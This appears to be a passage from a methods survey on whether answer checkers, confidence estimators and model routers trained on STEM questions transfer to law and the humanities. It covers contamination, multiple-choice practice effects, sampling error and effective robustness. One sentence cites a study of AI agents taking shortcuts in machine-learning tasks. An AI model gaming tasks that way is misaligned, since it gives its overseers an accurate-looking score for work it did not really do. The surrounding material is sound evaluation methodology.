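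*GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of recovery by showing the checker the whole solution. For each step, the checker takes as input the question, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the current step and all later steps. Adding the later steps reduced how often it put the first error in the wrong place, from 37.6 to 15.7 percent of cases.

GPRM was trained only on mathematics. It was trained first on 80,000 solutions in which a larger model had inserted and explained errors, and then with reinforcement learning on about 20,000 hard examples from PRM800K. The paper claims that GPRM's abilities "transfer effectively beyond mathematical domains" and offers two tests as evidence.

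In the first, GPRM had to find the earliest critical error in records of AI agents doing household, shopping and general assistant tasks. The 14-billion-parameter version found it in 54 percent of cases, and AgentDebug, a method built on GPT-4.1, in 45 percent. In the second, the four-billion-parameter version had to prefer correct responses to incorrect ones. Its accuracy was 71 percent on MATH, 67 percent on MMLU-Pro and 58 percent on the science questions of GPQA. A length-only baseline scored 50 percent on MATH and 48 percent on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA.

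These results are weak evidence of transfer to law or the humanities. The MMLU-Pro figure covers all subjects, and about half of that benchmark is STEM. Zhang and colleagues give no score for the Qwen3 model they started from. That model could probably judge many of these answers before any checker training, so it is unclear how much training on mathematics contributed to the 67 percent. GPT-4o mini, with no such training, scored 71 percent on the same MMLU-Pro comparisons.

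### Why mathematics-trained checkers add so little in law

VersaPRM gained 7.9 points in law and 4.3 in philosophy by choosing among solutions from the same model, so those solutions included correct answers that a checker could select. This makes lack of room for improvement the easiest explanation to reject. The evidence is less clear for history, where VersaPRM gained 1.5 points, but Lee and colleagues report significant gains for their generative outcome checker in every category.

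Poor labels also can't have caused the failure in law, because these checkers never trained on law labels. Label noise does matter for checkers such as VersaPRM, and may be lowering their scores. Solution length doesn't explain the failure in law either. After Zeng and colleagues removed overlong solutions and those with unreadable answers, an average of 105 out of 128 remained per engineering question, but nearly all 128 remained per law question. Length is a more plausible reason for the poor results in engineering.

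Missing knowledge must matter to some extent, since a checker that hasn't learned a legal rule can't detect that a solution misstates it. When Zeng and colleagues built a version of VersaPRM on a model specialised in mathematics, it did worse, which they attribute to its weaker general knowledge. But LlamaPRM800K and VersaPRM come from the same Llama model, and VersaPRM's extra training included only 500 law questions, too few to teach it much law. Most of the legal knowledge that VersaPRM uses was probably in the Llama model already, and training on mathematics had not taught LlamaPRM800K to apply it.

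Differences in style probably also contribute. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that process reward models give a step a higher score when it is padded without changing its meaning. Correcting for this in VersaPRM improved its choices in philosophy, economics and biology, among other categories. A checker that relies on such surface features in mathematics could easily misjudge legal writing, though Zheng and colleagues did not test law or history.

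If the main problem is unused knowledge, generative checkers should transfer better, because writing an assessment gives them a chance to recall the relevant rule. One of Lee and colleagues' results suggests this. When trained and tested on the same single category, discriminative checkers did much worse than those trained on all 14 categories, while generative checkers lost little and sometimes improved. The generative checkers evidently need fewer examples from other subjects. The comparison does not test transfer directly, which would require training a generative checker on the STEM categories alone and scoring it on law, history and philosophy.

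## Confidence estimators and routers under a change of subject

A confidence estimator is useful even when a model gives only one answer. A program can show the user the estimated probability that the answer is correct, withhold the answer if that probability is too low, or send the question to another model.

### How a component learns to predict correctness

Researchers train an estimator by having a language model answer thousands of questions, marking each answer right or wrong, and teaching the estimator to predict the marks. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues compared three designs. The simplest, the probe, used the activations of the language model's last layer. The second also trained the language model through LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model, so that the activations would carry more information about correctness. The third added a question asking whether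 the answer was correct and used the probability of "yes" as the confidence score.

An estimator can rank answers well and still give the wrong probabilities. AUROC measures only the ranking, while calibration error measures how far the probabilities are from the actual accuracy. To compute it, researchers group answers by confidence and average the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. An estimator that gives every law answer a confidence of 80 percent when half of them are right has a calibration error of 30 percentage points. Such errors matter because people act on the scores. Kapoor and colleagues found in a study with 181 participants that people used informative scores when deciding whether to accept a model's answer.

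AUROC can also mislead when a test mixes subjects. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of history questions and 50 percent of law questions correctly, and the test has equal numbers of each. An estimator that gives every history answer a confidence of 0.9 and every law answer 0.5 has an AUROC of 0.74 on the whole test. Within history or law alone, its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. This estimator has learned only which subjects are hard for the model, so it would have no basis for estimating confidence in a subject missing from its training data.

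### An early test with almost no social science

Kapoor and colleagues trained their estimators on about 20,000 questions from 16 datasets. To see which subjects these covered, they trained a classifier on ten questions from each MMLU subject and used it to sort the training questions into MMLU's four groups. The training set had a much larger share of STEM and humanities questions than MMLU has, and almost no social science. Even so, the third estimator, which combined LoRA with a worded question, performed about equally well in all four groups.

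This is encouraging, but the training set included humanities questions, so it is a milder test than training on STEM alone. Several of the datasets test everyday common sense, which fits none of MMLU's groups well, so the estimated shares are rough. The results include no comparison with an estimator trained on social science, which might have done better still.

Kapoor and colleagues ran a second experiment to test what the estimators had learned. They kept the mark for each of the model's answers but replaced the answer itself with an incorrect option. For example, if the model had correctly answered 240 watts to the question about the microwave oven, the new training example might pair the question with 60 watts and still be marked "correct". An estimator trained on such examples can learn which questions the model tends to get right, but not what a correct answer looks like.

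This estimator did about as well as a probe trained on the real answers, but much worse than the LoRA estimator trained on those answers. Much of what a simple probe learns may therefore concern the question rather than the answer. Classifiers that used general-purpose text embeddings, with no access to the language model's activations, were also about as good as the probe, which supports this interpretation.

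Kapoor and colleagues designed the swap to test whether estimators simply recognise topics with high error rates. The swap can't separate topics from other signs of difficulty, such as the number of steps a question needs. That distinction matters when the subject changes, because an error rate learned for physics is no use in law, but a sign that a question needs many steps might still help.

The estimators also judged answers to programming tasks, which none of the 16 datasets contained. For Mistral 7B, the LoRA estimator with a worded question reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.66 when the untrained model judged its own answers. Calibration error fell from 70 to 21 points. For LLaMA-2 7B, AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.80, but calibration error also rose, from 41 to 46 points. LLaMA-2 7B solved only 3.2 percent of the tasks, so its AUROC depends on very few correct answers. Still, the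 result shows that an estimator can rank answers well on a new kind of question even when its probabilities are poorly calibrated.

### A probe trained on medical questions

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) trained a probe on medicine and tested it on MMLU's STEM subjects. This transfer test was a side experiment in a study of whether changing a model's activations could correct its mistakes, which it mostly could not.

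Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each question ten times. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if it was longer than 200 tokens and at least six of the ten attempts at the question were right. The length condition made almost no difference, because over 99 percent of the wrong answers were that long. The label therefore covers wrong answers to questions that the model usually gets right, whatever caused the error.

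The probe used the activations at the last token of the finished answer. After training on medical questions, it was tested on distinguishing 223 overthinking answers to STEM questions from 223 matched correct ones. It was right 61.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A probe trained on the STEM questions themselves reached 70.0 percent. If both figures are the same kind of accuracy, the medical probe kept a little over half of the STEM probe's advantage over guessing.

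For the medical training data, Liu took the correct and wrong answers from the same questions. This removes the shortcut that the swapped-answer test exposed, since recognising a hard topic doesn't help to tell a right answer from a wrong one when both answer the same question. However, the test leaves out questions the model usually gets wrong, which are where a user most needs a warning, so the 61.4 percent doesn't measure how well the probe would detect errors in general. The probe was also trained on medicine and tested on STEM, rather than trained on STEM and tested on the humanities.

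Liu trained another probe on medical questions to predict correctness in general, and its performance fell substantially even though the subject stayed the same. Its AUROC was 0.72 on answers held out from the training data, but 0.61 on the benchmark's official test questions, which were also medical. Liu attributes the fall mainly to temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices and was 0.8 for the training answers and 0.1 for the test answers. New questions alone don't explain the fall, because the AUROC was still 0.73 when the training and validation data had no questions in common. Asking the model to state its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.64 on the test questions, slightly better than the probe, but this changed the prompt and lowered the model's accuracy.

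### From mathematics to science

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, used activations without training a network at all. They subtracted the activations at the start of a model's reasoning from those at the end, at every layer. They then averaged these differences over 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. A new solution counts as correct if its own difference, Δ, is closer to the average for correct solutions than to the average for incorrect ones. The distance to an average *V* is

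*d*(Δ, *V*) = (1/*L*) Σ*ₗ* ‖Δ*ₗ* − *Vₗ*‖

where *L* is the number of layers. If the distances were 4.0 to the correct average and 4.6 to the incorrect one, the method would accept the solution.

On the AIME 2024 competition problems, the method classified 80.9 percent of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions correctly, compared with 58.6 percent for GPT-4o when it judged only the final part of each response. For the stronger Polaris-4B, the method classified 81.1 percent correctly, but the published rates imply that about 78 percent of that model's solutions were correct, so accepting all of them would have scored almost as well. The method detected only 51 percent of Polaris-4B's wrong solutions.

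For their test outside mathematics, Liang and colleagues used GPQA and report that ranking solutions by distance improved the choice of answers. GPQA covers only science, so this is evidence of transfer within STEM, but it does not show whether averages built from mathematics would separate good legal reasoning from bad.

### How a router chooses a model

A router has less information than any of these estimators, because it must choose a model before it has an answer to examine. Varshney and colleagues' own router, SharedTrunkNet, uses an open model, the encoder, to process the question. It compresses the encoder's activations at the question's last token to between 50 and 300 numbers, then estimates the probability that each of nine language models will answer correctly.

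The researchers choose the encoder layer by a measure of how well its activations separate the two outcomes:

*J* = ‖*μ*₁ − *μ*₀‖² / (tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₀)

Here *μ*₁ is the average activation for questions a language model answered correctly, and *μ*₀ is the average for those it got wrong. The denominator measures how widely the activations spread around each average. A high *J* means the averages are far apart compared with the spread.

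The encoder can be a different model from the one whose success is being predicted. Activations from Qwen3.5-122B predicted, with an AUROC of 0.86, whether GPT-OSS-120B would answer correctly, compared with 0.80 for GPT-OSS-120B's own activations. Similarly, Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that Mistral 7B predicted the correctness of LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 7B did. Much of the signal therefore seems to reflect how hard a question is for language models in general.

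General difficulty is enough for a confidence score but not for routing, which depends on differences between models. The router gives each model *k* the score

*sₖ* = *λpₖ* − (1 − *λ*)*Cₖ*

and picks the highest. Here *pₖ* is the estimated probability of a correct answer, *Cₖ* is the expected cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and *λ* sets how much accuracy matters compared with cost.

Suppose a router trained on all subjects gives three models probabilities of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.70 of answering a law question correctly, while a router trained only on STEM gives them 0.55, 0.50 and 0.40. The second router's probabilities are each 0.30 lower, but both routers choose the first model. A change of subject can make the probabilities inaccurate without changing which model the router chooses.

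Including cost makes the choice of model more sensitive to changes in the probabilities. Suppose a strong model has a probability of 0.90 and a cost of 0.8, a cheap model has a probability of 0.60 and a cost of 0.1, and *λ* is 0.8. The strong model scores 0.56 and the cheap one 0.46, so the strong model is chosen. If a change of subject moved the probabilities to 0.75 and 0.65, the scores would be 0.44 and 0.50, and the cheap model would be chosen instead. Varshney and colleagues' tests of distribution shift can't reveal this kind of failure because they ignored cost.

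### Six routers on the humanities and social sciences

Varshney and colleagues ran the most direct test of STEM-to-non-STEM transfer for a component of this kind, training six routers on the 4,722 STEM questions and testing them on the 3,503 non-STEM questions. All except SharedTrunkNet use only the text of the question. The two multitask routers are neural networks, one with a separate network for each language model and one with a shared network. Matrix factorisation matches a list of numbers for the question with one for each language model. Nearest neighbours finds the 25 most similar training questions and counts which models answered them correctly. GraphRouter represents questions and models as linked nodes in a graph.

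The table gives the percentage of questions that the chosen models answered correctly. The reference is the same kind of router trained on the broad set.

| Router | Trained on STEM | Reference | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SharedTrunkNet | 88.15 | 88.90 | 0.74 |
| Separate multitask networks | 86.53 | 86.93 | 0.40 |
| Shared multitask network | 87.24 | 88.50 | 1.26 |
| Matrix factorisation | 81.87 | 85.98 | 4.11 |
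| Nearest neighbours | 85.36 | 85.78 | 0.43 |
| GraphRouter | 85.61 | 91.29 | 5.68 |

SharedTrunkNet has the highest score after STEM training. Two of the text-based routers lost less than it did, although Varshney and colleagues describe its loss as the smallest of the six.

Losses below one point could be due to chance. SharedTrunkNet's net loss of about 26 questions is within the 95 percent margin of error if one version succeeded and the other failed on at least 176 questions, or 5 percent of the test. Accuracy also varies randomly between training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.39 points for SharedTrunkNet's networks on the study's ordinary test for the same nine models. The final router averages five networks, which should reduce this variation. The paper gives margins of error for its main results but not for the tests of distribution shift.

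The test group also includes many questions from outside the humanities. Varshney and colleagues don't list its categories, but law, history and philosophy have 1,981 questions in MMLU-Pro, so at least 1,522 of the 3,503 test questions (43 percent) must come from other categories. These are most likely psychology and economics, because those two and the three humanities categories have 3,623 questions together, close to the number tested. A router could have lost more on law than the overall figure suggests, but there are no separate scores to check this.

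### Whether the reference trained on its own test questions

Besides having a larger training set, the reference may have had the more serious advantage of training on some of the questions used to test it. The nine-model dataset has 14,469 questions, and the standard split sets aside 15 percent, or about 2,170, for testing. If the reference used that split and trained on the rest, its training data must have included at least 1,333 of the 3,503 humanities and social science questions, because the test set is too small to hold them all.

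The true number is probably much higher. The split was designed to represent each part of the data in proportion, so it would have set aside only about 525 of the 3,503 questions. The reference would have trained on the other nearly 3,000, which were also used to score it. Varshney and colleagues call the questions "held-out", which is accurate for the STEM-only routers, but do not say they removed these questions from the reference's training set.

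GraphRouter's results make memorised questions a more likely explanation. On the study's ordinary test, where the questions were new to every router, GraphRouter scored 79.3 percent, compared with 82.2 percent for always using the best single model, and three of the other five routers beat it. But as a reference on the humanities and social sciences, it came first, 2.4 points ahead of SharedTrunkNet. Memorisation would also explain why nearest neighbours lost so little, because a stored copy of the test question is only one of the 25 votes.

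If the reference did train on test questions, its scores are too high and the losses in the table are too large. GraphRouter's loss of 5.68 points may be due more to the reference's memorisation of those questions than to the change of subject to law and history.

### How much there was to lose

A router must have some skill on its training subjects before a small drop in performance on new subjects can show that the skill carries over. On the ordinary test for these nine models, SharedTrunkNet beat the best single model by only 1.2 points. All nine models were right on 52.5 percent of the dataset's questions and all nine were wrong on 12.8 percent, so the choice of model could affect the result on only about a third of the questions.

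Varshney and colleagues do not report the best single model's score on the 3,503 test questions. If it were 86 percent, the STEM-trained SharedTrunkNet would have kept most of its advantage, but if it were 88 percent, the router would have added almost nothing, and a loss of 0.74 points would be most of the gain routing could offer. They could calculate this score without any new training, because they have every model's result on every question. They also report no AUROC for this test, so it is unclear how well the router's probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers in subjects such as law and history.

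### Holding out Humanity's Last Exam

Varshney and colleagues also removed Humanity's Last Exam from the training data and tested the routers on 1,225 of its questions. All six routers lost much more than in the first test.

| Router | Exam held out | Reference | Loss in points | AUROC, exam held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharedTrunkNet | 32.90 | 44.33 | 11.43 | 0.64 |
| Separate multitask networks | 12.82 | 39.02 | 26.20 | 0.55 |
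| Shared multitask network | 30.86 | 42.94 | 12.08 | 0.55 |
| Matrix factorisation | 19.02 | 41.63 | 22.61 | 0.54 |
| Nearest neighbours | 23.43 | 29.80 | 6.37 | 0.54 |
| GraphRouter | 32.90 | 49.96 | 17.06 | 0.55 |

These results suggest that a change in difficulty and source may hurt performance far more than a change of subject, but the reference has the same problem as before. A proportionate test set could contain 1,225 of these questions only if the dataset had over 8,000 of them, and the number of MMLU-Pro questions in the first test means it can have at most 6,244. GraphRouter again has the highest reference score.

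The loss also depends on how much the language models differ in accuracy. If nine models all score between 84 and 89 percent on a subject, even a poor choice of model lowers accuracy only slightly. The gaps between models can be wider on very hard questions, so the same mistake lowers accuracy more. Nearest neighbours had the smallest loss here partly because its reference was weak.

GraphRouter matched SharedTrunkNet's accuracy of 32.90 percent with an AUROC close to chance, which it could have done by sending most questions to a strong model without telling easy questions from hard ones. SharedTrunkNet's AUROC of 0.64 is therefore better evidence than its accuracy that some of its signal survived the change of subject. That AUROC is well below the 0.88 on the ordinary test, but the ordinary test mixed this exam with much easier questions, so a router could raise its AUROC just by recognising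 the exam's questions. A fair comparison needs the reference's AUROC on the exam alone, which the paper does not give.

### Unseen subjects with higher scores

An earlier router appeared to do better on subjects it had not been trained on. In *SELECTLLM*, Maurya, Srivatsa and Kochmar (2024) trained a small text classifier to predict which of seven language models would answer an MMLU question correctly. The two models with the highest predicted chances of being correct then each answered ten times, and a weighted vote decided the final answer.

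Maurya and colleagues trained a router on all subjects, and the system answered 65.81 percent of the test questions correctly. When they trained on one group of subjects and tested on another, it scored 79.75 percent. The two scores come from different questions, and the simplest explanation for the 14-point rise is that the unseen subjects were easier, though Maurya and colleagues take it as a sign that the router generalises. They do not name the unseen subjects or give the score of a router trained on them.

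Even the ordinary result shows little sign that the router is skilled at choosing models. Always using the two models with the best overall scores gave 65.75 percent accuracy, so the router correctly answered only about one more question in every 1,530. Maurya and colleagues also found that when the router selected only one or two models, it sent most questions to the best-performing ones. A router that makes nearly the same choice every time has little selection skill for a change of subject to reduce.

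In one more test, the router was trained on high-school questions and tested on college ones. It scored 58.97 percent, 7 points below the ordinary result. College questions are usually harder for the language models themselves, so this fall measures the router no better than the rise on unseen subjects does.

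## What a held-out-category score can and cannot show

A system trained on STEM questions may do well on law questions because it learned something general. It may also do well because its earlier training covered law, because the STEM questions taught it the test format, or because the law questions were easier. Researchers can rule out most of these other explanations, but usually only if they plan for them before training.

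### Pretraining and contamination

A model tested on held-out law questions has already seen legal text in pretraining, so its score can't show how it would handle a subject absent from its training data. The score can show whether training after pretraining helped or hurt the model's use of what it already knew, provided the researcher also reports the base model's score on the same questions.

Testing a model on material it has not seen would require questions about statutes or events more recent than its pretraining data. Checking whether a model has already seen an older test is difficult. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tried two detection methods on two model families and got inconclusive results in most cases, even though one family's pretraining data is public.

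Contamination is a narrower problem, in which the test questions influence training. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, describes three ways this can happen. Samples from a common source can end up in both the training and test sets. Test questions can be near-duplicates of training questions, which a search for identical text will miss. Researchers can also score so many versions of a system on one test that the results influence their decisions.

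In a subject experiment, the direction of the error depends on where the contamination happens. If the in-domain reference model was trained on its own test questions, as may have happened in the router study, the loss from STEM-only training looks larger than it is. Contamination in pretraining makes the loss look smaller. For example, if a model has memorised 30 percent of the law questions and answers them correctly whatever it is trained on later, a true gap of 10 points on the other questions shrinks to 7 points on the whole test.

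Researchers can protect the reference by keeping all questions that share a passage or source on the same side of its training–test split. They can also look for near-duplicates by comparing embeddings instead of exact wording.

### Practice on the test format

A model can improve on a law test without seeing any law questions, by getting better at multiple choice. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) measured how large this effect can be by comparing 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some after, when developers had begun to describe adding instructions and question-answering material to pretraining data. For the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

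The researchers then gave every model the same practice before testing it. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. The newer models' advantage disappeared. When the researchers gave the practice only to older models, those models gained a similar advantage over unpractised ones.

The original advantage could have come from memorised test questions, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also used two benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, that are usually scored without showing the model a list of options. The researcher compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each possible answer and takes the most probable one. Newer models had no clear advantage under this method, but they gained one when the same questions appeared in MMLU's format, with lettered options. Memorising the questions would probably have helped in both formats, so practice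 with multiple choice is the better explanation.

The same could happen when a researcher trains a model on ten-option physics questions and tests it on ten-option law questions. To correct for this, the researcher can first give the base model an equal amount of multiple-choice practice on unrelated material, then use its score as the baseline. The practice questions needn't closely resemble the test, since the MMLU practice set also removed the newer models' advantage on ARC and HellaSwag.

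This remedy has drawbacks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models need a lot of practice before the comparison is fair, and suitable questions don't exist for every task. In a subject experiment, extra practice after the STEM training might also overwrite some of the effect being studied, so it is safer to provide it beforehand or in a separate control version. Scoring the text of the answers takes less work, but it doesn't let the model write out its reasoning.

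### Unequal training sets

An in-domain reference often trains on more questions than the STEM-only version, as it did in the router study. The simplest correction is to replace some STEM questions with non-STEM ones instead of adding to them. If the STEM-only version trains on 4,000 questions, the reference could train on 3,000 of those and 1,000 non-STEM questions. Both versions should also train for the same number of steps.

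Replacing STEM questions with non-STEM ones removes some STEM practice, which might have helped with law. A researcher who can do another run could also train a version on all 4,000 STEM questions plus 1,000 non-STEM ones. If the version with replacement beats the STEM-only version, the amount of data can't be the reason. If only the larger set helps, the cause could be the new subjects or just the extra questions.

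### Unequal difficulty and ceilings

Scores also depend on how hard the questions are and how much room is left for improvement. Suppose one training method raises a law score from 50 to 60 percent and another raises a history score from 88 to 90 percent. The first gain is five times as large in points, but the methods removed similar shares of the errors, 20 and 17 percent. Faulty answer keys also lower the highest score a model can get by answering correctly, especially in professional law. For a router, it is more informative to report a separate score for the questions that only some of the available models get right.

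A gap in difficulty between the examples and the test questions doesn't always lower accuracy. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024) put ten worked examples in a model's prompt and then asked it hard MMLU questions. Easy examples worked as well as hard ones for models of every size tested. On some other datasets, accuracy fell as the examples became easier. These results concern examples in a prompt, so they may not apply to training, but they show that differences in difficulty and in subject can have separate effects.

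Researchers can control for difficulty by sorting questions into bands according to how many models answer them correctly, then comparing law and physics questions within each band. The models used for sorting should not be the ones under study. For example, if a researcher selects the questions that the base model missed on its first attempt, some of those misses will have been bad luck, so its score on them will tend to rise on a second attempt even without training.

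### Choosing settings on the held-out test

Training produces many candidate models because researchers try different settings and save checkpoints (copies of a model at different stages of training). *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured how much the method of choosing among candidates matters in image recognition. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks using nine methods and seven datasets. Each dataset contained several domains, such as photographs and cartoons of the same objects, and each training run left one domain out. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and selected the best in three ways.

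The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a method designed to make models rely only on features that work in every training domain. Colored MNIST is an artificial dataset of handwritten digits in which the link between an image and its label changes with the domain. The figures are percentages of correct answers on the held-out domain.

| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
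|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain left out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM was no better than ordinary training when settings were chosen on the training domains, but almost 12 points better when they were chosen on the test domain. A researcher who reported only the second result would conclude that IRM had solved the problem, when it had done so only with the help of test data.

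Leaving out each training domain in turn seems to be the worst way to choose settings, but about four fifths of its shortfall in ordinary training comes from Colored MNIST, so it may work better for real subjects. Another option is to keep a separate group only for choosing settings, as *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) did with medical data. In a STEM experiment, psychology could be that group, leaving law, history and philosophy for a single final test.

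Researchers can also fix the length of training in advance instead of selecting among checkpoints. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) did this in *Divergent Paths*, where they trained a small network to predict whether an AI agent would complete a task. They repeated each run with three random seeds and used the same held-out tasks for all the agents they studied.

### Sampling error

A test contains only a sample of the questions that someone could ask about a subject. For an accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is

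√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

An accuracy of 88 percent on 3,503 questions, about the size of the router result, has a standard error of 0.55 points. The 95 percent margin of error is about twice that, or 1.1 points. An accuracy of 36 percent on 145 questions, about the size of the law test for VersaPRM, has a standard error of 4.0 points and a margin of error of 7.8 points.

The difference between two systems has a larger error if each answers its own sample of questions. For two systems near 88 percent, with 3,503 questions each, the margin on the difference is about 1.5 points. If both answer the same questions, though, a researcher can ignore every question that both get right or both get wrong. Let *b* be the number that only the first system gets right and *c* the number that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its standard error is

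√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The table applies this to two systems 0.74 points apart, so that *b* − *c* is 26.

| Questions that only one system gets right | Standard error of the difference | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| 300 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| 712 (expected if errors are unrelated) | 0.76 | 1.49 |

The same 0.74-point loss is clearly larger than chance would explain in the first row but not in the others. If a paper reports only the two accuracies, readers cannot tell which row applies.

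For measures such as AUROC, researchers can get a paired margin by resampling. They draw a random set of test questions, with repeats allowed, recalculate both systems' scores on it, and record the difference. Repeating this many times shows how much the difference varies. Varshney and colleagues did this 1,000 times to compare their router with the strongest text-based one on their ordinary tests, and found a significant advantage in 10 of 12 comparisons.

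Smaller differences take many more questions to detect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference δ between two systems, a test needs roughly 7.84*d*/δ² questions, where *d* is the share of questions that only one of the two gets right. If *d* is 10 percent, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 1,960 questions, about as many as MMLU-Pro's law, history and philosophy categories contain together. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 7,840.

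A difference within the margin of error doesn't show that two systems are equally good. A loss of 0.74 points with a margin of 0.97 is consistent with anything from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 1.7, so it supports the claim that the loss is below 2 points, but not that it is zero.

These formulas cover only the randomness from the choice of questions, and training adds more. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the difference between one run of each version has a standard deviation of 0.57 points, even on a test with unlimited questions. Averaging five runs of each version would reduce that to 0.25 points.

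Choosing the best of several results tends to overstate accuracy. If 20 checkpoints have the same true accuracy and independent errors, the best score will on average be about 1.9 standard errors above that accuracy. This is 1 percentage point on the 3,503-question test and more than 7 on the 145-question test. Checkpoints from one training run usually get many of the same questions wrong, so the actual overstatement is likely to be smaller.

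### One split treated as many

A test can have many questions but cover few subjects. The 3,503 questions in the router study provide a lot of evidence about that particular mix of categories, but much less about subjects in general. Suppose training on STEM changes the scores in five held-out subjects by +1, 0, −1, −2 and −5 points, an average loss of 1.4 points. If those five are a random sample of the subjects of interest, the 95% margin of error on that average is 2.9 points, however many questions each subject has.

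Results on language models suggest that this variation between subjects is common. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* compared 15 models on questions sorted by subject. In 31 of the 105 pairs of models (29.5 percent), the model that was better at science was worse at art and sports. Pairs with similar overall scores typically differed by 1.2 points overall but by 4.7 points in the average subject. Some of that extra difference is sampling error, because each subject has fewer questions than the whole test.

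The minimum remedy is to report each subject separately. A stronger one is to repeat the training with different subjects left out. Repeating only the test, with new random samples from the same categories, does not show what would happen in other subjects.

### Comparing a score with the usual trend

A held-out score can rise just because a system has improved overall. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many image-recognition models on familiar and shifted test sets. Models that were more accurate on familiar images were usually more accurate on shifted ones too, and the relationship was nearly linear across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. It was weaker for some artificial image distortions and for a set of tissue images.

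If such a line exists, a researcher can ask whether a training method does better than the line predicts. The difference is called effective robustness:

effective robustness = held-out accuracy − β(in-domain accuracy)

Here β is the line fitted to a set of other models. In this invented example, their non-STEM accuracy is usually 25 points plus 0.7 times their STEM accuracy.

| System | STEM | Non-STEM | Predicted non-STEM | Effective robustness |
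|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Method A | 70 | 73 | 74 | −1 |
| Method B | 60 | 71 | 67 | +4 |

Method A has the best non-STEM score, so it is the best choice for a user who needs answers about law. But its non-STEM gain is slightly smaller than its STEM improvement would predict. Method B improved less on STEM, but its non-STEM gain is larger than that improvement would predict, so it is more interesting to someone studying transfer.

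Most general-purpose models have trained on many subjects, so a STEM-only model may fall below a line fitted to them just because its training was narrower. To compare two training methods fairly, a researcher could instead fit the line to models trained on different amounts of the same STEM data.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make held-out accuracy fall as in-domain accuracy rises. They also proved, for a simple linear classifier, conditions under which its error on new data must be large. Such noise is a realistic concern for answer checkers, since about a quarter of VersaPRM's training solutions had incorrect labels.

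Boglioni and colleagues ran a closely related test on language models. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on one dataset, using up to 128 examples, and tested them on seven others at several points during training. At each checkpoint *t*, they predicted the score on dataset *d* from the in-domain score and calculated the residual:

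*e*(*t*, *d*) = actual score − score predicted from in-domain accuracy

This is effective robustness measured within a single training run. They then checked whether residuals on different datasets were correlated. If generalisation were a single ability, a checkpoint that did better than expected on one new dataset would tend to do so on others. They found no consistent pattern. For the same two datasets, the correlation could be positive in one model and negative in another, and it didn't become stronger in larger models.

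Raw scores also varied widely. After training on one dataset, the largest OPT model scored 86.0 percent on a second and 49.7 percent on a third, where guessing would give 50. The study covers only one task and fairly old models with up to 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't show what happens when current models move from physics to law. But it gives a reason not to assume that a method that beats the trend in law will also do so in history.

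### Separating subject from format, source and difficulty

When the test comes from a different benchmark, a change of format alone can affect the score as much as the change of subject. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports that changing the symbols that label the options lowered accuracy on MMLU from 65 to 60 percent, and adding a distractor lowered it from 65 to 55 percent. These losses are larger than most of the losses attributed to a change of subject in the router study, though they concern a model's own answers rather than a router's choices.

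The way to separate the causes is to change one feature at a time. Suppose a system trained on MMLU-Pro's STEM questions is compared with an in-domain reference for each of these invented tests:

| Test questions | What has changed | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| New physics questions from MMLU-Pro | Nothing | 0 |
| Physics questions from another benchmark | Source | 3 |
| Law questions from MMLU-Pro | Subject | 2 |
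| Law questions from another benchmark | Source and subject | 7 |

The last row alone doesn't show how much of the 7-point loss is due to law. The middle rows show that changing the subject alone causes a 2-point loss and changing the source alone causes a 3-point loss. The remaining 2 points are lost only when both change. Each reference must be trained on the same kind of questions as those in its test, so the full comparison needs several references.

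Researchers can test the effects of format and difficulty the same way, by rewriting physics questions as open-ended ones or using harder physics questions before they change the subject. Varshney and colleagues' two tests of distribution shift can't separate these causes, because their exam test changed the difficulty, source and style of the questions together.

### What a multiple-choice test leaves out

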